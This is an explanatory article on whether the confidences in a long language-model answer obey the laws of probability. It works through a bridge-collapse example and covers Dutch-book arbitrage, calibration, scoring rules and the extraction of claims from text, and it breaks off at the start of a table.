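# Do the confidences in a long AI answer obey the laws of probability?

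## What it means for the claims in one answer to fit together

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text and writes text in reply to a question. Its answer to a hard question usually runs to several paragraphs and contains dozens of claims, some with a percentage and many more with a word such as "likely" or "possibly". The probability a model gives for a claim, in numbers or words, is its stated confidence. Philosophers call the degree of belief itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence, and a stated confidence may not accurately reflect a credence.

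Each confidence in a long answer can look reasonable on its own even when they can't all be right together. Suppose a road bridge has collapsed and an engineer asks a model for a report on the principal cause. Much of the structure lies at the bottom of a river and the builder's records are incomplete, so nobody will ever know the cause for certain. At different points in the report, the model gives a 50% probability that the principal cause was a material defect, 35% that it was a bad weld, 30% that it was poor steel, and 45% that it was not a material defect. A bad weld and poor steel are both material defects, and only one of them can be the principal cause.

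In 100 equally likely versions of the collapse, a material defect would be the principal cause in 50. The bad weld would be the cause in 35 of those and the poor steel in 30. Only one of them can be the principal cause in any version, so together they account for 65 versions, 15 too many even before any other material defect is counted. The 45% has a different fault. The cause either was a material defect or was not, so the 50% and the 45% should cover all 100 versions, but they cover only 95. Careless rounding might explain the missing five, but it cannot explain the first fault. Even if the model rounds to the nearest 5%, the weld and the steel come to at least 60% and the material defect to at most 52.5%.

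The imaginary versions are an informal way of stating a standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes coherence as a matter of how a person's opinions fit together. A probability distribution takes a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and gives each a number no lower than zero, so that the numbers sum to 1. The credence in a claim is the total for the possibilities in which that claim is true. A set of confidences is coherent if a single probability distribution yields them all. No distribution yields the four numbers in the bridge report, but one would if the model had given 65% to a material defect and 35% to its absence and kept its numbers for the weld and the steel.

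### How claims bear on one another

The confidences in two claims constrain each other only if the claims themselves do. A model can give almost any pair of confidences to "the river was high that week" and "the architect trained in Lyon" without being incoherent. But a long answer on one subject contains many claims that are more closely related.

If one claim entails another, it should not get more confidence than the claim it entails. A bad weld is a material defect, so an answer should not be more confident that the cause was a bad weld than that it was a material defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this rule No Drop and gives the example that nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that Eliot wrote more than five. The entailing claim is usually the more detailed one,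 so adding detail to a claim should never raise its confidence. Two claims that entail each other should get the same confidence, because they are the same claim in different words.

Two claims may also exclude each other, as the claims about the weld and the steel do. Their confidences must not add up to more than 100%, and if both claims entail a third, they must not add up to more than the confidence in that third claim. The bridge report breaks the second limit because it gives the weld 35% and the steel 30%, a total of 65%, but gives the defect only 50%. A reader who compared these claims two at a time would miss the error, since 35% and 30% are each below 50% and their sum is below 100%.

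A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the confidences in its members must sum to 100%. For example, the possible causes of a failure could be partitioned into "a bad weld, poor steel, some other material defect, no material defect". The smallest partition is a claim and its negation. Long answers rarely give a full partition, because writers usually leave out "none of the above". A report that names three rival causes at 30%, 25% and 20% can still be coherent, because the remaining 25% covers causes it does not name.

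The last of these ties is conjunction, in which one claim joins several others, as in "a bad weld started the collapse, and the inspectors had overlooked it." A conjunction entails each of its parts, so its confidence must not exceed that of its least likely part. The confidences of the parts also set a minimum. If two claims receive 80% and 70%, they fail in 20 and 30 of the hundred imaginary versions, so both must hold in at least 50. Explanations of accidents consist largely of conjunctions, since each new step adds another claim.

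All of this assumes that the words keep the same meaning and the evidence stays the same. If the model had been discussing contributing factors instead of the principal cause, a bad weld and poor steel could both have played a part, and 35% and 30% would fit within 50% as long as both contributed in at least 15 of the versions. If a model gives the weld 35% and then raises that to 60% after taking account of a laboratory finding, the two figures don't conflict.

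Confidences given in separate conversations must still fit together. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a person asked about rain on one occasion, and about rain and cold on another, should still not rate the combination as more likely than rain alone. They also caution that a violation can mean either that the underlying credences do not fit together or that the method of eliciting them has distorted them, and a reader cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

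*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues against holding a model to norms of coherence if it was trained only to continue text, because that text contradicts itself and a faithful copy would too. Once developers train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, the paper argues, its internal states can acquire truth as their standard, and the norms apply to it much as they apply to people. This argument assumes that models have internal states that represent the world, which is disputed. The engineer with the bridge report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because anyone who means to act on the confidences needs them to fit together whether or not the model has beliefs.

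### Consistency, calibration and accuracy

Coherence differs from logical consistency, which applies to statements made without stated confidences. A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true. Either property can occur without the other. For example, "The cause was a material defect" and "the cause was a bad weld" are consistent, but a model that gave them 50% and 60% would be incoherent.

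More surprisingly, confidences can cohere while the plain assertions drawn from them contradict each other. The repaired bridge report gives 65% to a material defect, 35% to the weld and 30% to the steel, which leaves nothing for any other defect. An editor who turned every claim above 60% into a plain assertion would assert that the cause was a material defect (65%), that it was not a bad weld (65%) and that it was not poor steel (70%). These cannot all be true, because the report allows for no other defect. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so an editor who rounded that up would assert that every ticket loses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, for any threshold short of certainty, a large enough lottery produces this contradiction.

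Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, recalls noticing as a student that a mathematics textbook author stood behind every statement in the book, yet acknowledged in the preface that errors must remain. Makinson concluded that the author was being reasonable, even though these beliefs are inconsistent when taken together. An AI answer with a notice about possible mistakes is in nearly the same position, although "may contain mistakes" is weaker than "contains mistakes". Giving each claim a confidence removes the puzzle. If an answer makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. The answer can therefore coherently give 99% to every claim and 63% to "at least one of these is wrong". A long and uncertain answer should be held to coherence rather than consistency, because an honest writer can achieve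 it.

A model's confidence is usually judged by its calibration, meaning that, for example, 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. Matta and colleagues explain a well-known loophole in this standard. A forecaster who gives every claim the same confidence, equal to the overall share of claims that turn out true, has a calibration error of exactly zero.

Suppose such a forecaster covers 100 collapses whose causes were found, and rates the same four claims as in the bridge report each time, always at 40%. In 60 collapses the cause was a bad weld or poor steel, so "a material defect" and one of the two specific kinds were true. In the other 40 only one claim was true, either "a material defect" or "not a material defect". In total, 160 of the 400 claims were true, which is 40%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But its confidences in a material defect and in no material defect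 add up to 80% instead of 100%, and it gives the weld and the steel together twice as much as the material defect that includes them both.

The forecaster's 40% for "a material defect" looks good only because the tally pools that claim with less likely ones. The claim was true in at least 60 of the 100 cases. Someone who matched the frequency for each of the four claims separately would automatically be coherent, since frequencies in a fixed set of cases add up as probabilities should. Some philosophers have based a defence of the probability laws on this fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) sets out the main difficulty with that defence, which is that there is no agreed method for deciding which claims are similar enough to count together. The choice is close to arbitrary for a single bridge collapse with its own particular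 circumstances.

A confidence is more accurate the closer it is to 100% for a true claim or 0% for a false one. A calibrated confidence can still be very inaccurate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A confidence of 0.1% that the first toss lands heads matches the frequency of heads exactly, but it is almost as inaccurate as possible because that toss did land heads.

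Coherent confidences can be less accurate than incoherent ones. Someone might be certain that a bad weld brought the bridge down when in fact a barge struck a pier. That person would give 100% to the weld and to a material defect, and 0% to poor steel and to the absence of a defect. These four numbers are coherent, but three of them are as wrong as possible. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances from the truth. It is 3 for these numbers and about 0.77 for the model's incoherent 50%, 35%, 30% and 45%, so the incoherent report is the better choice of the two.

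Coherence has some connection with accuracy. For any incoherent set of confidences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth on this measure however the facts turn out, but most coherent sets are not guaranteed to be closer. One engineer can give the weld 90% and another 5%, and both can be coherent. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent starting opinion is permissible. A failed coherence check therefore proves that at least one number in the answer has to change, without showing which, while an answer can pass with nearly any opinion about the bridge.

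### Claims that nobody can check soon

Checking whether claims fit together is a weaker test than checking calibration or accuracy, but it is useful because the stronger tests are not always possible. Calibration requires a record of outcomes, and accuracy requires the truth. We will have neither for the cause of the bridge collapse. A forecast that a sister bridge will stand for another thirty years can eventually be checked, but only long after the council has decided whether to close the road. Expert judgments may never be checked against an outcome, since no later event will settle a question such as whether the inspection regime was adequate for its time. People still ask models such questions and act on the answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) observe in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that users may simply trust that a model's forecasts come from a coherent picture of the world. We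 can start testing that trust as soon as the model answers, because the test requires no outcomes.

Incoherent probabilities also cause harm by themselves, before anyone learns which claims are true. Suppose the council wants to divide an inspection budget for its other bridges between materials and everything else, in proportion to the probabilities in the report. An official who reads the page on material defects will assign half the money to materials. A colleague who adds up the pages on welds and steel will assign 65%, and both will have followed the report. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe the same danger in automated systems, where software flags a claim or calls in a human once a probability crosses a threshold. If a system is 70% confident that the evidence supports a claim and 60% confident that it does not, what the software does will depend on how someone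 happened to phrase the question.

Li and colleagues put 480 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and measured the probability it gave to "yes" as the first word of its reply. In 196 pairs, that probability was below one half for both a statement and its negation, so software with a threshold at one half would have rejected both. There is also some evidence that incoherence can signal factual errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found this across seven leading models when the incoherence on an item persisted.

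## The probability laws and how to measure a violation

Confidences fit together if they obey a handful of laws, all of which follow from three axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives one version of these axioms: no probability is below zero, every logical truth has probability 1, and if claims A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), where P(A) is the probability of A.

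The derivations of these laws are all about as short as this one for the entailment rule. If A entails B, then B can be true either with A or without it. These cases are mutually exclusive, and the first has probability P(A), so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

| Law | Formula | Case from the bridge report |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A material defect at 50% and no material defect at 45% add up to 95%, five points short. |
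| Entailment | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | A bad weld at 35% stays below a material defect at 50%, as it should. |
| Additivity over a partition | P(B) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) if the A's exclude each other and together make up B | The 50% for a material defect should equal 35% for the weld, plus 30% for the steel, plus all other defects, which would need −15%. |
| Bounds on a conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | If the weld gets 35% and "the inspectors were careless" gets 80%, the two together must get between 15% and 35%. |
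| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | See below. |

The law of total probability governs claims with an "if", which are common in accident reports. P(A given B) is the probability of A if B is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). In the repaired bridge report, the probability of a material defect is 65% and the probability of no defect is 35%. Suppose the model adds that the collapse began at mid-span with 80% probability if there was a material defect, and with 20% probability if there was not. The overall probability of a mid-span start must then be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. A model that gives it 70% on another page is incoherent. Even a reader with no opinion about the defect can rule out any figure below 20% or above 80%, because the overall probability is a weighted average of those two.

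The laws also have a geometric form, which helps in measuring violations. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) treats the probabilities that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both as the coordinates of a point in space. The coherent points fill a tetrahedron. Each corner represents one kind of day (warm and rainy, warm and dry, and so on), with 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The faces are set by the bounds on a conjunction and the rule that no probability is negative. More generally, for any number of claims, a list of confidences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible lists of ones and zeros. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) credits this result to earlier work by de Finetti.

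### Betting against the report

Counting broken laws is a poor way to measure incoherence. The count is the same whether the confidences in a partition add up to 100.1% or 150%, and a single bad number can break several laws at once. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti laid the groundwork for a better measure by treating confidences as prices for bets.

Suppose a bettor can buy bets from the model or sell bets to it, in any amounts, and the model must trade at prices set by its own confidences. A bet pays 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a bet on the weld claim, at 35% confidence, costs 0.35. By de Finetti's theorem, the confidences are coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees the bettor a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book.

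One direction of the theorem follows from taking averages. If some distribution yields all the prices, then every bet's average payoff under that distribution equals its price. Any combination of bets therefore breaks even on average, so it cannot make money in every possible case. For the other direction, the coherent points fill a solid, and each face of the solid corresponds to an inequality. An incoherent list lies outside the solid, so it violates at least one of these inequalities, and that inequality determines a set of bets that makes money in every case.

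The bridge report violates the inequality P(weld) + P(steel) ≤ P(material defect). The bettor therefore buys the underpriced side and sells the overpriced side, trading a third of a unit of each claim. Buying "material defect" costs 0.50/3, or about 0.167, and selling "bad weld" and "poor steel" brings in a total of 0.65/3, or about 0.217, so the bettor is 0.05 ahead before anyone has looked for the cause.

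The bettor keeps a profit of at least 0.05 however the bets are settled. If the cause was the weld, the bettor collects a third of a unit on the material defect and pays out a third on the weld. The payments are the same if the cause was the steel. If there was no material defect, no money changes hands. If it was some other material defect, the bettor collects a third and owes nothing, which brings the profit to about 0.38.

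Andrews and Sarkar write the search for the best bets as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the goal and all the limits are linear:

arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, positive for a bet bought and negative for a bet sold. The index j runs over the possible cases (weld, steel, other defect or no defect in the bridge example), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in case j and 0 if it is false. The inner minimum is the bettor's result in the worst case, and the outer maximum is the best such result over all allowed stakes. The total stake is limited because a bettor could otherwise increase any sure profit indefinitely by betting more.

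Betting on the bridge report's other fault earns a sure profit of only 0.025, because half a unit each of "material defect" and "no material defect" costs 0.475 and always pays 0.5. No combination of bets totaling one unit can guarantee more than 0.05 from the report. Confidences of 55% for a material defect, 30% for the weld, 25% for the steel and 45% for no material defect are coherent, because they come from a distribution that gives other material defects zero probability. Each is within five points of the report's number, and the bettor has no sure profit at these prices. Going back to the report's prices changes each price by at most 0.05 per unit. Since the bettor stakes only one unit in total, this raises the guaranteed profit by at most 0.05.

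The same reasoning shows that, for any answer, the sure profit never exceeds the largest change needed to make the numbers coherent, when we choose the coherent numbers to keep that largest change as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit always reaches this limit, using a game in which an opponent chooses how probable each case is and tries to keep the bettor's profit low. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole unit on the claim whose price is furthest from its probability, and expects to earn exactly that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution whose largest disagreement with the model is as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the bettor does equally well when moving first, without knowing the distribution, so the profit is guaranteed whichever case is true.

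The arbitrage profit can therefore be understood without betting. It is the smallest margin of error, in percentage points, that would make the set coherent if each confidence could be off by up to that much. For the bridge report, that margin is five points, but rounding to the nearest 5% can explain only two and a half. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short version of the proof and credits the result to earlier researchers.

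A bettor can also profit when the whole is priced above the sum of its parts. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to its falling in either, which is 3.34 points more than the sum. Buying a third of a unit of the bet on each range and selling a third of a unit of the bet on either guarantees a profit of about 0.011, a third of that gap.

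A gap of a given size yields a smaller profit when it is spread over more claims. If a report lists ten rival causes whose confidences add up to 110%, the bettor sells a tenth of a unit of each and makes only 0.01, since lowering every number by one point would remove the excess. Someone dividing a budget by those ten numbers would still overspend by a tenth. If the checker includes more claims, the profit can rise but never fall, because the bettor can ignore the extra ones. A fifty-claim answer may therefore show a higher profit than a five-claim answer just because the bettor had more claims to bet on.

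### Ten claims at 95%

The bounds on a conjunction are wide when an answer is long. Suppose the report makes ten claims about the collapse and the model gives each a confidence of 95%. In a hundred imaginary versions of the collapse, each claim fails in five. If the failures never overlap, one claim fails in each of 50 versions, and all ten hold in the other 50. If the failures always coincide, all ten hold in 95. The model's confidence that the whole report is right can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If the claims are independent, it must be 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%.

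Figures near 95% and near 60% are both coherent, and the right one depends on where the claims come from. Ten claims taken from the same maintenance log may well be true or false together, because a forged log would undermine them all, so a figure near 95% is reasonable. If the ten claims come from unrelated sources, the figure should be near 60%.

The laws of probability do not permit "98% sure that all of this is right" when none of the ten claims has more than 95% confidence. A bettor could buy half a unit of one claim at 95%, sell half a unit of the conjunction at 98%, and make at least 0.015. Too little confidence in the conjunction is also incoherent, though it earns the bettor less. If the conjunction has 40%, ten points below the minimum, the best bets involve all ten claims and the conjunction, and they earn only about 0.009.

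The same limits apply to the author in the preface paradox, who stands behind every statement in a book but expects the book to contain some error. An author who gives each of ten claims 95% can coherently give "at least one of these is wrong" anything from 5% to 50%, but 2% would be too low. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule of inference. It is still usable, but a writer may lose some confidence with each claim added.

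Patrick Suppes first proved a theorem that limits the loss for every valid argument, not only conjunctions, and Ernest Adams made it central to his logic of probability. As Adams and Levine state it, a conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Ten premises at 95% have a total uncertainty of 50%, so anything that follows from them must have a probability of at least 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some probability distribution makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum.

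When an argument doesn't need all its premises, adding up their uncertainties sets the minimum confidence for the conclusion too low. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the weld was cracked, 80% that the spring inspection skipped it, and 80% that the autumn inspection skipped it. It concludes that the weld was cracked and at least one inspection skipped it. The uncertainties (10, 20 and 20 points) add up to 50, which guarantees the conclusion only 50%. But the conclusion still follows without either one of the inspection premises, though not without both, so a refined version of the theorem gives those two premises half weight. The uncertainty is then at most 10 + 10 + 10 points, and the conclusion must get at least 70%.

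The sum also applies along a chain, where each conclusion becomes a premise of the next step. If a chain starts from a laboratory finding at 95% and takes six steps, each adding one premise at 97%, the uncertainty at the end is at most 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 points, so the final conclusion should get at least 77%. Dragonevskiy extends this to models that are only roughly coherent. If each step may miss the rule by one point, the misses also add up, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 71%.

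These guarantees set only a minimum for the confidence in a conclusion. The last claim in a chain may be true for reasons the chain does not mention, so giving it 99% after six shaky steps is not in itself incoherent. Dragonevskiy presents an overstated conclusion as a chance for a sure profit, but it is one only when other claims in the answer set an upper limit on its probability, as each of the ten claims does for their conjunction. A reader who suspects that a long explanation is overconfident can ask the model how likely the whole explanation is, including every step. That confidence should be no higher than the model's confidence in the weakest step.

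Often the premises have only approximate probabilities. Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson showed that, given a range for each premise's probability, linear programming can find the tightest lower and upper limits on the conclusion's probability. A checker can therefore treat "likely" as a range of values and still test what follows from it.

### Why nobody can check everything

Once someone has listed the possible cases, a computer can solve the linear program quickly, but the list can be very long. Ten claims allow up to 1,024 combinations of true and false, and thirty allow more than a billion. Logical ties between the claims rule out some combinations, and sometimes nearly all of them. If ten claims each name a rival cause, only eleven cases remain, one for each cause and one for none of them. Andrews and Sarkar could run complete checks because even their largest set of forecasts, about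 a stock's returns over four days, had only 256 possible outcomes. The claims in a long report overlap in less regular ways.

Deciding whether an arbitrary set of confidences is coherent is an NP-complete problem. If the set is coherent, a short proof exists in the form of a probability distribution that yields the confidences and needs at most one more case than there are claims. Anyone can verify such a distribution with simple arithmetic, but computer scientists believe that no method can find one quickly for every set of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hailperin's and Nilsson's calculation as unfeasible in real applications for the same reason.

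A practical checker can test only small groups of claims, such as pairs and triples. Dragonevskiy shows that for any fixed group size, the work grows manageably with the length of the answer. Fifty claims contain 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a computer can check each one in an instant. Any violation found this way is genuine, because a bettor could make a sure profit from the claims in that group without betting on the others.

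Finding no violation proves much less than finding one. Checks on pairs miss the excess in the bridge report, and checks on triples can miss an excess too. Suppose a report names four causes that exclude each other and gives each of them 30%. Any two add up to 60% and any three to 90%, so checks on pairs and triples pass. But all four add up to 120%, and selling a quarter of a unit of each guarantees a profit of at least 0.05. With five rival causes at 24% each, even groups of four would pass, because they add up to 96%.

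Asking for extra confidences can sometimes close the gap. The checker could ask how likely it is that the cause was one of the first two, and then one of the first three. A model that passes every check on a triple must answer 60% and 90%. The 90% then clashes with the fourth cause's 30% in a simple pair, because the two add up to 120%. If the model gives lower answers to avoid that clash, it fails one of the earlier checks instead. This works well for rival causes, where it is obvious which combinations to ask about. When the claims involve many conjunctions and conditionals, the number of useful combinations can itself become unmanageable.

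### Why incoherence counts as a fault

A language model has no money to lose, and an incoherent person can decline a ruinous set of bets or might never meet a bettor clever enough to offer them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reviews a long debate over whether a possible loss shows anything wrong with a set of credences. Alan Hájek adds that someone who would sell the bridge bets at a sure loss would also take the other side of them at a sure gain. If the danger of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the chance of a sure gain looks like a reason not to be. Hájek's own repair is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person is then at no disadvantage, because anyone who accepts favourable bets can also take a sure gain if one is offered.

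Another objection is that being willing to accept each of two bets doesn't mean being willing to accept both. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The law of additivity depends on combining bets, since the bettor in the bridge example must trade three at once. Measuring the stakes by their worth to the person, rather than in dollars, helps, but it requires assumptions about how values add up that have little to do with probability. Brian Hedden also points out a circularity, since calling a bet at 50% fair already assumes that the other side has a probability of 50%, which is the law of complements.

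Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher who first mentioned the argument in 1926, had a reply to the worries about actual losses. He thought the bets expose an inconsistency that exists whether or not anybody bets. A person who breaks the laws of probability values the same option differently depending on how someone describes it. In the bridge report, a bet on "weld or steel" can never pay more than a bet on "material defect", yet the model prices the two parts of the first bet at 0.65 in total and the material defect at 0.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument establishes a fault in how a person evaluates options, provided that credences guide those evaluations as the argument assumes. It doubts that the argument shows incoherent credences to be irrational by themselves.

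Most of this debate matters little for measuring incoherence, because the arbitrage profit equals a distance between two lists of numbers, which is the same whether or not anyone would accept the bets. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit as a measure of incoherence rather than a forecast of anyone's earnings. But the distance alone does not explain why a reader should care about it, and the best explanation does not involve money.

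A scoring rule measures accuracy by giving each confidence a penalty that depends on how far it was from the truth. The Brier score, for example, uses the squared distance. Predd and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if forecasters always expect the smallest penalty from reporting their real credence. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a credence of 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%. Plain distance is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but 0.47 for reporting 65%.

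Predd and colleagues prove that the Brier score's guarantee extends to every continuous proper scoring rule. Under any such rule, each incoherent list has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case, and no coherent list has such an alternative. For the bridge report, the coherent numbers that capped the bettor's profit (55%, 30%, 25% and 45%) also happen to be the nearest to the original by squared distance, and they have a lower Brier penalty than the original whatever the cause was.

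| Principal cause | Brier penalty for the report | Brier penalty for the coherent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A bad weld | 0.9650 | 0.9575 |
| Poor steel | 1.0650 | 1.0575 |
| Another material defect | 0.6650 | 0.5575 |
| No material defect | 0.7650 | 0.7575 |

The guaranteed improvement of 0.0075 is the squared distance between the two lists, since three of the four numbers moved by 0.05. Hess and Levine restate the theorem to say that the improvement is always at least as large as the distance to the nearest coherent list, with distance measured in the way that matches the scoring rule. The improvement here is small because the report was only moderately incoherent. We can obtain it without knowing the cause of the collapse, so the theorem is also useful for repairing answers.

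This argument avoids several of the objections to the betting argument. Nobody has to accept a wager or value money in a particular way, and there is no counterpart to Hájek's sure gain, because an incoherent list never beats a coherent one in every case. The argument assumes that total inaccuracy is the sum of the penalties for the separate claims. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs by Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss remove that assumption but still require a continuous scoring rule.

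The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection, which is that different proper scoring rules may favour different replacements. A person could then face several coherent alternatives, each guaranteed to be better by one standard and possibly much worse by another, and might reasonably keep the original numbers. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a further objection about evidence. Suppose the 35% for the weld came straight from a reliable record of how often such welds fail. Every coherent list that beats the bridge report in all four cases under the Brier score changes that 35%, so the engineer could guarantee a better total only by giving up the one number with good evidence behind it. The sensible response is to keep the 35% and change the others, as the repaired report with 65% for a material defect does, even though that version is less accurate than the original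 if there was no defect.

Both the betting argument and the accuracy argument also require certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has worked out. If someone knows that a mathematical claim is either provable or refutable but has no idea which, giving it 50% seems reasonable. It is still incoherent, because the claim should get 100% if it is provable and 0% if it is refutable. Similarly, one claim in an engineering report may follow from another only after pages of stress calculations, and a model whose confidences in the two claims violate the probability laws may not have done those calculations. That explanation doesn't apply if the model gives a bad weld a higher probability than a material defect, because a bad weld is a material defect by the meaning of the words.

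## Finding the claims and their confidences in running text

The laws of probability apply to a list of claims with a number beside each, but language models rarely write such lists. To check the bridge report, a reader must first split the text into claims, add back the context each claim needs from its paragraph, and mark which claims are only suppositions or quotations. The reader must then work out how the claims relate to one another and attach a confidence to each. An error at any step can make the report seem to violate the laws when it doesn't, or hide a real violation.

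### From prose to a list of claims

Researchers usually use another language model to split an answer into claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to break long answers into "atomic" claims, each holding one piece of information and making sense by itself. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, used a smaller model and allowed at most 15 words per claim. There is no agreed rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, leave the boundary undefined and rely on a language model to find it.

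This kind of splitting works better for fact-checking than for checking coherence, because it breaks up conjunctions. Suppose the bridge report gives 20% to "a bad weld caused the collapse and the inspectors had overlooked it". If the splitter copies the 20% to both halves, the weld appears to have 20% here and 35% elsewhere, and the checker reports a false violation. If the report instead gave the conjunction 40%, it would be incoherent, since the conjunction can't be likelier than the weld alone, at 35%. But a checker that splits the sentence and then asks the model about each half would miss this, because the conjunction is no longer on the list. The list therefore has to include the conjunction as well as its parts.

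Abbasli and colleagues' extractor replaces pronouns with the things they stand for, but a claim can also lose other context when it is extracted. The report might give 60% to "the steel was poor" in a passage about laboratory samples, and 30% to poor steel as the principal cause. These are compatible, but they appear to conflict if an extractor shortens both to "poor steel". An extractor can also cause the checker to miss a real contradiction. If the summary gives 25% to "a defect of this kind", meaning any material defect, that contradicts the earlier 50%, but the checker can't match the two claims if the extractor leaves the phrase as it stands.

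A checker has to record a conditional claim together with its condition. Without the conditions, the 80%, 20% and 59% that the repaired report gives to a mid-span start look like three different confidences in one claim. If the checker leaves conditional claims out, it will miss an overall figure that contradicts them. It also has to work out whether the model agrees with a number it quotes. If the report mentions that the builder's lawyers put a material defect at 10%, that is the lawyers' confidence and doesn't contradict the model's 50%. But if the model writes that the laboratory "rightly" gave poor steel 45%, it has adopted that number, which contradicts its own 30%, and a checker that discards every quotation would miss the contradiction.

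The next step is to label which claims entail or exclude which others. A labeller that doesn't recognize that welds and steel are materials will miss the bridge report's main fault. One that treats "the welds were cracked" (70%) and "the steel was poor" (60%) as mutually exclusive will wrongly report an excess of 30 points, since both can be true of the same bridge. Even a labeller that is right 99% of the time gets about 12 of the 1,225 pairs in a fifty-claim answer wrong, so if real violations are rare, a large share of the reported ones could be labelling mistakes.

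A step in an argument often depends on several earlier steps together, which pairs of claims don't capture. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw a graph with arrows to each claim from the earlier claims it depends on. They call an answer "coherently factual" if every claim follows from the ones before it, the question and accepted knowledge. Coherence in this sense concerns missing support and ignores probabilities. Their method removes risky claims without leaving later steps unsupported, and it uses examples that people have already marked to set the cutoff. On mathematical problems it reached 90% factuality by this standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the approach to scientific text.

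A probability checker could use the same graphs. If some earlier claims are enough to establish a later one, its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of theirs, as the previous section explained. But GPT-4o's graphs often contain unnecessary arrows. These do little harm when the aim is to remove unsupported steps, but in a probability check each unnecessary premise raises the limit and may hide a violation. A missing premise makes the limit too low and may cause the checker to report a violation where there is none.

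The final step, attaching a confidence, is difficult because a hedge often covers more than its own sentence. Suppose the report reads, "A bad weld probably failed first. The failed weld then overloaded the deck." The second sentence has no hedge, and it entails the claim in the first. If the checker treats the second sentence as certain, the report will appear to assign the more detailed claim a higher probability, although most readers would carry the "probably" over. But a checker that applies the nearest hedge to every unhedged sentence will miss the error when a report does present a guess and later treat it as certain.

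### Four sources of confidence

A checker can take a claim's confidence from the numbers a model states, its hedging words, its token probabilities, or the agreement among repeated answers. Stated numbers and hedges measure the confidence the model expresses in its text. Numbers are more precise than hedges, but most sentences in a long answer don't have one.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. One way to estimate the model's confidence in a claim is to ask it whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability of "true". Another is to average over the tokens of the claim itself, as Abbasli and colleagues did for models whose probabilities they could see. This average partly measures wording, so "a defective weldment" will usually score lower than "a bad weld", a more common phrase with the same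 meaning.

For the fourth source, the checker asks for the whole report many times and counts how often a claim recurs. The result depends heavily on how the checker counts reports that don't mention the claim. Suppose 2 of 20 new reports name a bad weld as the cause, none says it wasn't the cause, and 18 never mention welds. The claim gets a confidence of 10% if the checker counts those 18 reports against it, but 100% if the checker leaves them out.

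*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared both ways of counting with three ways of asking the model about its own claims. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the share of true claims for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Source of the confidence | Biographies | Questions on 38 topics | Subjects from real user chats |
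|---|---|---|---|
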